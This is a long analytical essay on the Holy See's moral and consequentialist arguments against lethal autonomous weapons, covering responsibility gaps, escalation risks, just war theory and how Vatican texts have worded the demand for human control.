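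Some philosophers would reject the second premise as a claim about all possible machines. They think a mind consists of what it does, so a machine that did everything a conscience does would have one. The Vatican note rejects this view in a footnote, which holds that even an artificial general intelligence that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". That answer rests on the Church's belief in a spiritual soul, which many governments would not put in a treaty. Governments can regulate the drones that armies are buying now without settling the matter, since hardly anyone thinks a drone's targeting software has a conscience.

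### The victim's dignity

Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) attributes to both popes the view that surrendering lethal decisions to algorithms degrades human dignity, though the popes sometimes mean different people's dignity. At the G7, Francis worried about people losing the power to decide about their own lives. He said that human dignity depended on proper control over the choices of AI programs, a line the Holy See quoted to the GGE in August 2024. The Vatican note draws on the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought that people humiliate themselves when they blame machines for their problems. Leo is more concerned with those who die, and writes that AI makes war more impersonal and reduces its victims to data.

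In Catholic teaching, people have dignity simply because God created them, and nothing can take it away. So a drone cannot destroy its victim's dignity, but the people who launch it can fail to respect that dignity. What respect requires is less clear in war, when one side may lawfully kill the other. The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested in 1972 that even an attacker must treat his enemy as a person, someone to whom he could in principle justify what he is doing. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2016. He argued that people who send out a machine to find its own victims no longer relate to those victims in this way.

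During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell was lying within range of the enemy trenches when a half-dressed soldier ran along the parapet, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He wrote that the man had stopped being a "Fascist" and was "visibly a fellow-creature". The law of war would have allowed the shot, and a robot that followed the law perfectly would have fired.

However, most killing in modern war involves no moment when the attacker recognises the target as a person. A gunner who shells a grid square ten miles away doesn't see the people he may kill. A soldier who dies there gets no more consideration than one whom a drone picks out, and arguably less, because the drone's software has at least checked that he is a soldier. Recognising someone as a person doesn't always lead to mercy, either. A guard who humiliates a prisoner knows that he is dealing with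 a person, because there would otherwise be no point in humiliating him.

The Holy See accepts part of this objection. Tomasi found a deficit in remotely piloted drones too, and the Vatican note quotes Francis's complaint that remote control has weakened people's sense of the devastation weapons cause. This position is consistent, but it makes autonomous weapons an extreme case of a problem that artillery and cruise missiles also raise, and the Holy See has not asked the CCW to ban those.

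The gunner still differs from the drone because, before each round, he could hear that refugees have entered the village or decide that he has had enough. The chance that he will stop is small, but it lasts as long as a person has to act. It is gone once people have launched an autonomous weapon that they cannot recall. Francis made a related point to the G7 about programs that advise judges on whether to let prisoners serve their sentences at home. He said that people develop and can surprise us, and that a machine cannot take this into account. Programmers can teach a drone to recognise a white flag or raised hands, but only because they thought of those signs beforehand.

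This argument applies only when a weapon targets a person, so it supports the narrower ban that the Holy See requested in November 2026 more strongly than a ban on all LAWS. Sparrow also conceded that what counts as disrespect towards an enemy depends partly on convention, so the argument could weaken if soldiers came to regard such weapons as normal.

### Who answers for the death

Sparrow had earlier made a different argument, about what philosophers now call the responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for learning machines in general, and Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) dealt with the military case. Sparrow began from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs a column of soldiers who have already surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon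 could behave unexpectedly, and the commander did not choose this target and could not have predicted it. Nobody can punish the weapon, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compared it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for adults to control fully but is too young to take the blame. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

The usual reply is that the commander should be held liable. Commanders already take responsibility for weapons that sometimes go astray, and an officer who knows he will answer for whatever a drone does has a good reason to test it and limit where it goes. The law is adequate in clear cases. If he sends a drone into a town knowing it cannot tell civilians from soldiers, a court can convict him of an unlawful attack, just as if he had fired an indiscriminate rocket.

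Prosecutors would have more trouble if the officer had been careful. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, an officer answers for crimes that he should have prevented his subordinates from committing. A drone has no intentions and so cannot commit a crime, which means there is no crime for him to have prevented. Legislators could make him liable whether or not he was at fault. The widow would then have someone to sue, and the army would have a reason to be careful. But it would be unfair to blame an officer who took every reasonable precaution, so there would still be no one who fairly deserves the blame, which is the gap that Sparrow described.

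Human decisions can also leave no one criminally liable for wrongful deaths. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. People chose the target, passed on the coordinates and fired. The US military disciplined sixteen of them but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators found that none had known they were attacking a hospital. If a just war requires someone to be criminally liable for every wrongful death, human soldiers don't meet that standard either.

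The Holy See has described the problem of responsibility in two ways. Monsignor Pacho told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that when autonomous weapons "become" the combatants, the burden of responsibility disappears, as Crux reported. According to the Vatican note, however, only a human person can be morally responsible, and it is unworthy of people to transfer responsibility to a machine. If the note is right, responsibility stays with the people who built, bought and launched the weapon. Leo takes this view in the encyclical, where he requires people at each of these stages to answer for their decisions.

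The note's version is easier to defend than Pacho's, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If people remain responsible for what their weapons do, that gives governments a reason to make them keep records and accept liability, but not to ban every such weapon. The Holy See Mission may have recognized this when it said in May 2025 that human control is a moral responsibility as well as a matter of legal accountability.

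A commander who is liable for an autonomous drone also cannot give a reason for killing a particular man, as a pilot can. If a widow asks why her husband died, the pilot can tell her that he mistook a camera tripod for a rifle. That is a terrible answer, but it is about her husband. The commander can tell her only that the software classed him as a fighter, and that in tests it was right 98 times out of 100. This explains why the commander trusted the drone, but nobody had a reason for killing her husband in particular.

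### What "choose" has to mean

All these arguments rely on the premise that a machine can take a decision away from people. Some critics deny this, arguing that a machine never chooses anything and only carries out instructions, since the people who deploy it have already decided. The US government holds a version of this view. *The Neanderthal and the Terminator*, a comment piece on the Catholic news site ICN, quotes a Department of Defense paper of March 2026, according to which human judgement over the use of force requires broader human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. The writer, Craig Hesketh, opposes these weapons but similarly says that they "discharge and embody the brutality of our will".

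The Holy See largely agrees that machines cannot choose, which puts it in an awkward position. If machines are objects that cannot decide, as Balestrero said, then nobody can give them a decision, and the fourth step of Leo's argument forbids something impossible. The Vatican note says in a footnote that its terms for what AI does are figurative. The US bishops describe autonomous weapons as "preprogrammed" with profiles of their targets, yet say the weapons can, in theory, make battlefield decisions independently of human control.

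Landmines are a useful comparison because nobody thinks they can reason. In an October statement on conventional weapons, the Holy See Mission (2025) made this comparison. It said that landmines are incompatible with the principles of humanity because anyone, especially innocent civilians, can set them off by accident, and that "the same concern" applies to all weapons that operate without meaningful human control.

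If choosing means weighing reasons, as Orwell did, then neither a mine nor any drone now in service chooses, and Francis's sentence would be true but would forbid nothing. If choosing means what Francis called a technical choice, then even a mine makes one, because it either explodes or doesn't according to a fixed criterion, a few kilograms of pressure. The fuse of an anti-tank shell that goes off when it hits something hard also makes a technical choice, though the Holy See has not asked armies to give up fuses.

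The comparison suggests a meaning in between. The soldier who buried the mine decided where it would lie and how much weight would set it off, but not whom it would kill or when. The mine's mechanism determined that when a farmer stepped on it, perhaps years after anyone had last thought about it. In the sense the Holy See needs, then, a machine chooses when its response to its surroundings determines whom it attacks, after people have stopped judging. An anti-tank shell does not choose, because a gunner picked the tank seconds before. An artillery shell does not choose either, because although it may kill someone the gunner never saw, it will land in the same place whoever is there.

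The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines makes nearly the same distinction. It bans mines designed to be set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A soldier may still use a similar charge if he watches the path and sets it off himself. The treaty treats the two weapons differently because of who triggers them, even though the explosive and the wounds can be the same.

On this reading, the critics are right that people decide, but their objection is much weaker. The soldier who buried the mine decided to let a mechanism determine who would die. The Holy See can object to that decision without supposing that a mine or a drone has a will of its own. The wrong is in what people do, and "No machine should ever choose" is shorthand for a duty that people have.

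Read literally, the Italian version of the sentence would go further and bar machines from choosing *whether* to take life. That would rule out a safety device that blocks a soldier's shot, because the device also settles whether someone dies. The Holy See is unlikely to want that, given Leo's remark about letting AI models establish boundaries.

This meaning allows for degrees, unlike the popes' absolute wording. A mine may lie in a field for thirty years while the war ends and children start to play there. A drone may search for targets for ten minutes over a stretch of sea that its operators have just checked. In both cases a mechanism determines what is attacked, but the drone's operators know almost everything relevant about what it will find. The US position is most convincing for such short, limited missions. It is much weaker for a drone that searches a city for days, because "how,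 when, where, and why" does not cover whom the drone attacks.

The comparison with mines also does not extend to a weapon that could tell civilians from soldiers, because the mission's stated complaint about mines is that innocent civilians set them off. To object to such a weapon, the Holy See has to rely on the principle in the mission's next sentence, that people must not surrender decisions over life and death to machines.

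### A machine that made fewer mistakes

Some manufacturers already say their machines are better than people at this work. ICN reports that Colby Adcock, the head of the American company Scout AI, told *Time* that AI agents could replace the entire "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to destroying it, and were "way better and faster and smarter". Suppose he is right, and that in a hundred comparable attacks soldiers kill ten civilians by mistake while machines kill four.

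Leo means his argument to hold even if a machine would be more consistent than a person. He raises that possibility at the start of paragraph 198 and answers that moral judgement is not calculation, however good the calculation. "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable," he writes. Catholic ethics allows for rules that hold whatever the consequences. The Church teaches that torture is wrong even when it would save lives, so evidence that torture works would not change the teaching.

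But the comparison with torture is imperfect. Torture is wrong whoever carries it out, whereas the Church allows that a soldier may sometimes kill in defence. Even Leo, who doubts just war theory, upholds the right to self-defence in the strictest sense. If a soldier may kill a particular enemy and a machine may not, the wrong must lie in how the decision is made rather than in the enemy's death.

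Courts offer a closer comparison. Many people would refuse to let a program send anyone to prison, even if it convicted the guilty and cleared the innocent more reliably than juries do, because they think a defendant has a right to be judged by other people, who can listen to him and must explain themselves. Francis had something like this in mind when he warned the G7 against letting a machine make the final decision about a prisoner's future. An enemy soldier gets no hearing, though, so this argument for human judgement is weaker in war than in court.

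The risk of mistakes also falls on different people. A defendant who insists on a jury accepts that risk himself, but in war, the six additional civilians who die under the human system gain nothing from a person having made the decision. If asked beforehand, they would probably have chosen the machine. Anyone who defends an absolute rule on the ground of human dignity owes them an explanation, and paragraph 198 does not contain one.

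The Holy See could reply that an average does not show how the mistakes occur. Soldiers make different mistakes at different times, but a thousand drones with the same software can all make the same mistake at once, for example after an enemy has learned to make ambulances look like rocket launchers. The figures also count only breaches of the law, so they would leave out Orwell's half-dressed soldier, whom it would have been lawful to kill. And if the machines made attacks seem so easy that armies launched three hundred instead of a hundred, they would kill twelve civilians by mistake instead of four.

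These replies may be correct, but they depend on facts about software and armies that could turn out to be different. A defender of Leo's rule who relies on these replies has given up the claim that the rule holds no matter what the machine can do.

Adcock compares a person alone with a machine alone, but a machine that can tell a tripod from a rifle can also warn the gunner before he fires. If he listens, the army gets much of the benefit of the machine's better recognition while a person still decides whether to kill. The machine can even lock the trigger, on the reading of Leo's paragraph that allows this. This works for the man on the roof, where the gunner has some time to look again, but not against a swarm that arrives in seconds, or when the gunner is so used to the machine being right that he fires at whatever it marks.

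## The argument that autonomous weapons make war easier to start and harder to contain

A weapon that makes fewer mistakes in each attack can still kill more people if governments attack more often. The Holy See therefore also objects to the consequences of autonomous weapons. In paragraph 197 of the encyclical, Leo XIV writes that they make war more "feasible" and less subject to human control because they are increasingly easy to deploy. He says this violates the principle that armed force is only a last resort in legitimate self-defence.

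Monsignor Pacho told the Conference on Disarmament in February that autonomous weapons were "dangerously lowering the threshold for conflict", according to Crux. In a joint statement in August, which Silverman quotes, Guterres and Spoljaric warned against designing weapons that "make it easier to wage war".

Leo predicts that leaders will fight more readily when fewer of their soldiers are at risk, that attackers who never see their victims will show less restraint, that cheap weapons will reach more armed groups, and that opposing machines will escalate a fight before anyone can stop it. A government can accept this argument whatever it thinks about conscience in machines, so the argument may persuade more delegates than the moral claim does. But it needs evidence, and Leo gives none. He also grants, in paragraph 183, that AI can improve the protection of civilians.

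### Fewer soldiers at risk

Voters tend to turn against wars that kill their own soldiers. The political scientist John Mueller found in 1973 that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time US casualties grew tenfold. On that pattern, support falls as much when casualties rise from a hundred to a thousand as when they rise from a thousand to ten thousand. A government that sends machines first avoids the early casualties, each of which would reduce support more than a later one.

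Low risk can weaken legal checks too. A 1973 American law requires the president to end hostilities after about sixty days unless Congress approves them. When the bombing of Libya passed that limit in 2011, the Obama administration argued that the campaign did not count as hostilities, partly because the United States had no troops on the ground and was unlikely to lose anyone. The argument did not depend on uncrewed weapons, since many of the aircraft over Libya had pilots.

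In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and an Iranian commander said his forces had spared a crewed aircraft nearby. President Trump prepared a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. This incident is harder to classify because the absence of a crew made Iran more willing to shoot but Trump less willing to retaliate. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg also found that national security professionals in wargames retaliated less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft.

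None of this evidence is about autonomous weapons. A pilot who flies a drone over Yemen from a base in Nevada is already safe, so removing him from the decision does not make him safer. Autonomy instead adds scale, because a few people can launch a thousand drones that would otherwise need hundreds of pilots.

The prediction also depends on leaders being reluctant to lose soldiers. Russia's government has kept fighting in Ukraine despite hundreds of thousands of Russian casualties since 2022. The argument fits better with the leaders Leo describes in paragraph 208, who might use a war to distract people from trouble at home, because such a war works as a distraction only while few of their soldiers die.

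### Distance from the killing

Leo writes in paragraph 199 that any technology that lets people attack without seeing a human face "lowers the moral threshold of conflict". The ICRC blog post *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) likewise objects that the person who authorises an autonomous attack "is never made to look the killing in the eye".

Some experimental evidence supports this. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man what they believed were painful electric shocks. When the man was in another room, 65% of them went on to the highest voltage, compared with 30% when they had to hold his hand down on the shock plate. However, the volunteers were civilians in a laboratory, and soldiers have training meant to overcome this reluctance.

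Killing from a distance can still distress the people who do it. Wayne Chappelle and other US Air Force researchers surveyed more than a thousand drone operators and reported in 2014 that about 4% had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, though the operators were thousands of miles from any danger. An operator may watch a man for days, see him with his children, then see the missile hit and stay to count the bodies. So what an attacker sees probably matters more than how far away he is. The operators' distress shows that distance had not made the killing unreal to them, though it doesn't show that they killed fewer people.

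Autonomous weapons distance people from killing even more than remotely piloted ones do. An operator in Nevada has to look at the target, whereas an army can send out a drone that finds its own targets with no one watching. The Holy See's objection here is therefore specific to autonomy, unlike its objection about soldiers' safety. But distance helps explain how people fight more than why wars begin, since the politicians who start wars have nearly always done so from an office.

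### Cheap weapons in more hands

The Holy See warned early of an arms race. Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) quotes Archbishop Jurkovič asking states to act promptly to prevent "an arms race and the increase of inequalities and instability". In paragraph 196, Leo describes jihadists, private militias and criminal networks that have no reason to end war because it is a source of income for them. A weapon that lets such groups keep fighting with few recruits would suit them.

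Armed groups have taken up drones. In the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State dropped grenades on Iraqi troops from small, shop-bought quadcopters, each steered by a fighter. There is much less evidence of autonomous weapons being used. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces allied to Libya's government had used drones programmed to attack without a data link, but did not establish that any drone had picked out and killed someone by itself. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper written for the November review conference, describes autonomous weapons as already in use and "spreading fast".

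Armed groups are likely to get autonomous weapons because the software is easy to copy. Training it to recognise a truck takes data and skill, but a copy costs almost nothing and can run on a small computer bolted to a cheap drone. When Leo presented the encyclical, he compared disarming AI with nuclear disarmament, in a speech that the Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026) quotes at length. The comparison is discouraging on proliferation, since nuclear weapons have spread slowly largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make, and targeting software has no such bottleneck.

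A militia would not sign a treaty on autonomous weapons. The ban on anti-personnel mines reduced factory production, and many governments destroyed their stocks, but armed groups went on making their own mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise stop states from making sophisticated models and passing them to the militias they sponsor, but it could do little about a group with a hobby drone and a copied program.

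Jurkovič's fear of greater inequality looks less convincing than it did in 2018. Cheap drones have helped Ukraine hold off an invasion by Russia, which has a larger army and economy. Such weapons don't always favour the stronger side, though their spread may well make the world less stable.

### Algorithms against algorithms

The Holy See's working paper, as quoted by Catholic Culture, warned of "rapid and uncontrollable escalation" between opposing algorithms. Such escalation could happen even if neither side's software malfunctioned.

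Two booksellers on Amazon produced a harmless example of automated escalation in 2011. One seller's program set the price of a book about flies at 0.9983 times its rival's price, while the rival's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each rule made sense alone, but since 0.9983 × 1.27 is about 1.27, each round raised both prices by roughly 27%. The book's price passed $23 million before anyone noticed.

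Two navies might patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats. One might program its boats to close in on any vessel that switches on its targeting radar, while the other might program its boats to switch on their targeting radar when a vessel comes close. Either rule could pass every test at home, because the problem arises only when the two rules interact, and neither navy will show the other its code.

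*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes the general danger of harmful interactions between automated systems, which is greatest when the systems operate without awareness of each other. Its examples are civilian, such as market crashes and energy supply failures. In the American "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped drive share prices down by more than 5% in a few minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. An exchange can order such a pause because every trader uses its system, but nobody can impose one on two hostile navies.

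The military evidence comes mostly from wargames. In one set in East Asia, which the RAND Corporation published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. But a wargame reflects its designers' assumptions, and no war is known to have started this way. *AI and International Security* (2023), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, treats miscalculation and escalation as separate risks. A government miscalculates when it misreads what the other side is doing. Two navies could escalate even if both had read the situation correctly, if their autonomous boats had already fired.

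The speed of autonomous weapons makes war both easier to start and harder to contain. United Nations University points out that when a system acts almost as soon as it forecasts a threat, the usual chances for diplomacy disappear. In paragraph 198, Leo raises the related concern that AI turns defence into "threat prediction". A commander whose software predicts a 90% chance of attack within the hour has a strong reason to fire first, and his opponent's software may predict the same about him.

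This is the best of the Holy See's arguments from consequences, because it depends on machines acting without waiting for people. But it doesn't match the treaty the Holy See wants. The two navies' boats carry no crews and might fire only at each other, so they could be regulated rather than banned under the proposal. They could still start a war between the two countries. To address this risk, states would need rules about where autonomous weapons may operate in a crisis and how fast they may respond, whatever their targets.

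### What a defender would give up

The most careful Catholic reply is Craig Albert's *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, published in July 2026. Albert, who directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University in Georgia, argues that AI could reduce harm to civilians. Software might identify targets more accurately, detect civilians gathered nearby and estimate damage better, which would allow smaller strikes. He also argues that authoritarian states and armed groups are racing to use the technology without ethical limits, so democracies that abstained would endanger the vulnerable people the pope wants to protect.

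Albert concedes that there is not enough evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties, and that the recent wars in Gaza and Iran lend weight to the pope's warning. He agrees with Leo that armies should not use fully autonomous weapons. He wants enforceable law instead of voluntary principles, with Congress withholding money from programmes that do not comply. He also wants the United States to make responsible standards a condition of arms purchases, intelligence sharing and joint operations with its allies.

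So the two men disagree mainly about other military uses of AI. But Albert's argument about adversaries also applies to autonomous weapons. If an army endangers civilians by giving up targeting software that its enemy will use, it also endangers them by giving up autonomous drones that its enemy will use. Albert would give up the drones but not the software because he thinks people must keep the decision to kill. A general who doesn't share that moral view could use the rest of Albert's argument to justify autonomous weapons.

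Ukraine is such a general's best example. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between drone and pilot, often just before impact. Ukrainian engineers responded with drones that lock onto a vehicle the pilot has marked and steer themselves over the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Because a person has picked the vehicle, these drones would probably fall outside the GGE's definition of LAWS, and the Holy See's demands would not cover them.

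The hard case is a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found a target, and can either turn back or search by itself. A Ukrainian commander may know that a valley is full of Russian armour and that the last villagers left months ago. If he obeys a moratorium and the Russians ignore it, their drones will hunt his vehicles while his fly home. He has alternatives, such as drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, but the cable limits their range and can snag or break.

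A defender may also want autonomous weapons to protect his own soldiers. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010, in defence of remotely piloted drones, that it is wrong to order someone to take a deadly risk if a machine can do the job as well without it. A defender can extend that principle to a drone operating without its pilot. Many of his soldiers are conscripts who had no say in whether there would be a war, and sending machines in their place keeps them alive, even though the same safety might tempt an aggressor to attack.

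Autonomous weapons could also make war less likely by deterring invasion, an argument Albert does not make. An invader who expects to face thousands of cheap drones may decide not to attack. This effect depends on whether the weapons help the defender more than the attacker, which could change with the technology. In Ukraine, drones have made it very dangerous for either side to mass its tanks, which favours defence. But if a surprise swarm could destroy the other side's drones on the ground, both sides would have a reason to strike first.

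Leo answers the argument for deterrence in general terms. He writes in paragraph 204 that armed equilibrium is more fragile than it was in the Cold War because many more actors are now armed. In paragraph 205 he says that the truly irresponsible policy is a realism that treats war as inevitable. He is right that deterrence is harder among many parties, especially when it may be unclear who attacked, as he notes of cyberattacks. But his answer is unlikely to satisfy a government whose country is being invaded.

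International law doesn't accept military necessity as an excuse for using a banned weapon, and most states have renounced chemical weapons even where they would be useful. But a government that needs a weapon has a reason to refuse a ban on it. Chemical weapons were easier to renounce because modern armies had other ways to achieve the same military aims. The Holy See would have to show that Ukraine also has alternatives to autonomous weapons, or accept that a defender who follows its rule will sometimes lose lives and territory as a result.

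### Paragraph 192 and just war theory

Since the encyclical, people have also disputed whether a defender may fight at all. In paragraph 192 Leo calls just war theory "now outdated" and complains that people have used it to justify any kind of war. In Albert's summary, the theory permits going to war only when a proper authority is resisting grave and certain aggression, peaceful alternatives have failed, success is a serious prospect, and the war will not cause greater evils than it prevents.

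Leo makes an exception for "self-defense in the strictest sense". In a footnote reproduced by CCJR (2026), a council of centres for Jewish-Christian relations, he notes that the Catechism allows military defence under "rigorous conditions of moral legitimacy". He fears that people will stretch this permission to cover even "preventive" attacks. A government that trusts its software to predict an enemy's attack could easily use it to justify striking first.

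Some Catholics think Leo has gone too far. *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory*, published by the Catholic media organisation Word on Fire, argues that the encyclical leans towards pacifism and calls this ironic, since Augustine developed just war theory to answer Christians who thought they must be pacifists. It quotes the scholar Daniel Mahoney, who calls Leo's teaching "functional pacifism", and Robert Royal, who thinks it places too much faith in dialogue. Albert doubts that the theory is outdated, because aggressors still exist and the tools that make diplomacy easier can help them too.

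The USCCB, the US bishops' conference, views the encyclical more favourably, as a new framework for limiting technology in war. Maryann Cusimano Love, in the Arms Control Association's article, welcomes it as a call to build peace as well as to disarm AI. In *Just war in the age of AI* (2026), published in the British Catholic weekly The Tablet, Tobias Winright and four co-authors take a position between the two camps. They hold that calling just war theory outdated doesn't excuse anyone from asking when strict self-defence permits armed force. Any answer to that question will need conditions, which will probably be much like the old ones.

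Writers outside the Catholic press have defended just war theory as a restraint. The Washington Stand describes it as a framework meant to make war harder to justify. The Daily Signal's *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory* (2026) points out that it also governs conduct once a war has begun, through the duties of distinction and proportionality. The Holy See relies on the same duties in Geneva but draws them from humanitarian law, so its working paper can leave out the just war debate without weakening its argument.

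The case against autonomous weapons doesn't depend on paragraph 192. The moral claim concerns who decides to kill, and it applies equally in just and unjust wars. The threshold argument even uses one of just war theory's conditions, the "last resort" in paragraph 197. A Catholic who rejects paragraph 192 can still accept paragraph 197. A strict pacifist would find paragraph 197 less useful, because rifles and trucks also make war more feasible and he would have no special reason to single out drones.

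The threshold argument has less force, however, when a country is fighting strictly in self-defence. Ukraine did not start its war, and autonomous weapons cannot make a country more willing to enter a war already forced on it. The Holy See can still tell the Ukrainian commander that his drones may escalate the fighting or that others will copy them. If he replies that the valley is empty of civilians and that the Russians are building the same drones anyway, only the moral claim remains.

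## How the Vatican texts define human control

The Holy See holds that a person must make any decision to kill, so it has to explain when a person has really made one. Suppose a drone sends its operator a blurred shape labelled "tank" and gives her four seconds to approve the attack. If she presses the button, few people would say that she was in control. Popes and Vatican diplomats have described the control they want in about ten ways since 2014. Only one of their texts, a working paper from 2016, comes close to defining it.

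### Where the phrase came from

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in a paper in April 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. The group replied that ministers needed to explain what such control involved, and it called for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. They started from two beliefs that most people share: that a machine should not use force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. They use "meaningful" to rule out the second case. In their view, control requires predictable and transparent technology, accurate information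 for the user, a chance to act in time, and someone who is accountable.

The phrase "meaningful human control" suited diplomats because they could agree on it before they agreed on much else. They had trouble defining autonomy, and the phrase let them discuss what people should do instead of what machines could do. Each government could also interpret it differently. One that wanted a ban could argue that no lethal autonomous weapons system was under meaningful control, while one whose warships carried automatic guns could argue that the crews controlled them well enough. Several delegations were using the phrase by the first expert meeting in May 2014.

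The United States preferred the wording of its own 2012 directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement by deciding to launch a weapon, whereas control suggests that he can still affect what it does after launch. The GGE's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" includes both terms.

In his May 2014 statement, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint, Archbishop Tomasi asked for meaningful human "involvement" and "intervention" but did not use the word "control". "Involvement" is the weaker term, since a mechanic who refuels a drone is also involved in the attack.

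### Changes of wording since 2014

The Holy See's wordings from 2014 to 2016 are all in de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's volume. Catholic News Agency is the source for the 2021 wording. Diplomats at the Holy See Mission in New York used the May 2025 wording. Silverman quotes Leo's October 2026 appeal, and Catholic World Report quotes the working paper from that November.

| Text | Wording | What people are to control or oversee |
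|---|---|---|
| Tomasi's statement, May 2014 | "meaningful human involvement" | Lethal decision-making |
| Paper on ethical questions, April 2015 | "absolute human supervision"; "effective control by human beings" | Weapons able to kill |
| Working paper, April 2016 | "human control" that is "significant" | Robots with some autonomy |
| Holy See's call, 2021 | "meaningful human control" | Weapon systems |
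| Francis's message for the World Day of Peace, January 2024 | "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" | Weapon systems |
| Francis's G7 address, June 2024 | English: "ever greater and proper human control"; Italian: *un sempre maggiore e significativo controllo umano* | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| Statement in New York, May 2025 | "meaningful human control" | Decisions over life and death |
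| *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 | "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" | The decision to use lethal force |
| Leo's appeal, October 2026 | "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" | Decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force |
| Working paper, November 2026 | "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" | Decisions over life and death in war |

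Some of the differences come from translation. In the Italian text of his G7 address, Francis asked for control that was *significativo*, the usual Italian word for "meaningful" in this debate. The Vatican's English translators wrote "proper", so ANSA's "meaningful human control" was closer to what he said than the official English version. The possible mistranslation carried over to Geneva, where the Holy See's delegation quoted "proper" to the GGE in its statement of 26 August 2024, reposted on the blog Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire (2024). Delegates had argued over this adjective for ten years, but they could not tell from the quotation that the pope had taken a side.

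The term "significant" control in the 2016 paper probably comes from the French *significatif*, which French speakers use for "meaningful". Lambert, writing in de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, says that "meaningful" here refers to "effective". Similarly, the encyclical's "self-aware" and the October appeal's "informed" may both come from a word like the Italian *consapevole*, which can mean either. If so, Leo may not have intended a difference between them, though English-speaking diplomats will read one into the texts.

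The wording of the peace message came from the Holy See's diplomats. Archbishop Gallagher had used it at the General Assembly three months earlier, and Zengarini reports that Monsignor Putzer was already pairing "adequate" with "meaningful" in December 2021.

The change from "control" to "oversight" is harder to attribute to translators. Someone who controls a weapon determines what it does, while someone who oversees it may only watch and step in if something goes wrong. Oversight could therefore allow a human "on the loop", who can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. Leo asked for oversight in October, between two texts that use "control". The encyclical has the most authority of the three, and the working paper repeats its wording, so "oversight" in October looks like an imprecise phrase rather than a concession.

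The texts also differ on what people should control. In 2021 and in the peace message it was weapon systems, but since 2025 it has been decisions. For example, a pilot who bombs a building that software picked out fully controls his aircraft, but the newer wording raises the question of whether anyone controlled the decision to bomb that building.

### Paragraphs 199 and 200

In the encyclical, Leo XIV writes that a generic ethics is not enough for military AI. He proposes assessing it by personal responsibility, the time people have to judge, and the protection of civilians. From these criteria he derives requirements that he calls non-negotiable. Armies must be able to reconstruct how they reached a decision, people must control the use of lethal force, and states must agree on a shared framework to curb the arms race and protect civilians.

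Leo asks for a chain of responsibility that is "identifiable and verifiable". The matching requirement applies to "all systems used in a war setting", so it covers decision-support systems as well as LAWS. For a targeting program, an army might log the images the program used, the score it gave a building, the software version, and how long an officer had the file open before approving the strike. Investigators could later show, for example, that he approved it after six seconds. Knowing about the log might have slowed him down, but the log itself would not have.

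What it means to reconstruct a decision is less clear when the software is a neural network, which learns from examples and stores what it has learned as millions of numbers. Engineers can rerun the calculation exactly and still be unable to explain why the network classed a van as a rocket launcher. Most current software could meet Leo's requirement if he means only that people must be able to repeat the steps, but much of it could not if he means that they must be able to give the reasons.

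Under the criterion about time, speed and efficiency should never be "the supreme motivating force" behind irreversible decisions in war. Leo sets no minimum time for a decision, and an army could reply that speed is only one of the things it considers. But he treats haste as a moral problem in itself, even when it causes no mistakes, so an officer who guesses correctly in four seconds has still not exercised judgment.

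Leo writes that target selection and the use of force must not confuse combatants with non-combatants or ignore the effect on defenceless people. This criterion differs from the others because more accurate software could help to meet it by making such confusion less common. The software would not give anyone more time to think or make anyone more responsible.

In the sentence on control, Leo forbids leaving the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". The "or" means that a process is ruled out if it is either one. A land mine is automated but not opaque, since anyone can understand a pressure plate. A list of suspects from a program that nobody can explain is opaque, even if a person prints it and takes it to the commander. Leo does not say how far a person may rely on an opaque list before that person has in effect left the decision to it.

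### Who decides, about what, and when

Leo XIV requires "human" control without saying which human should have it. He says that the people who design, train, authorise and employ the technology must answer for their decisions, but a person can be accountable for a weapon without controlling it. An engineer, for example, may have to answer for a fault in her code, but she has no control over a strike carried out two years later by an army she has never dealt with.

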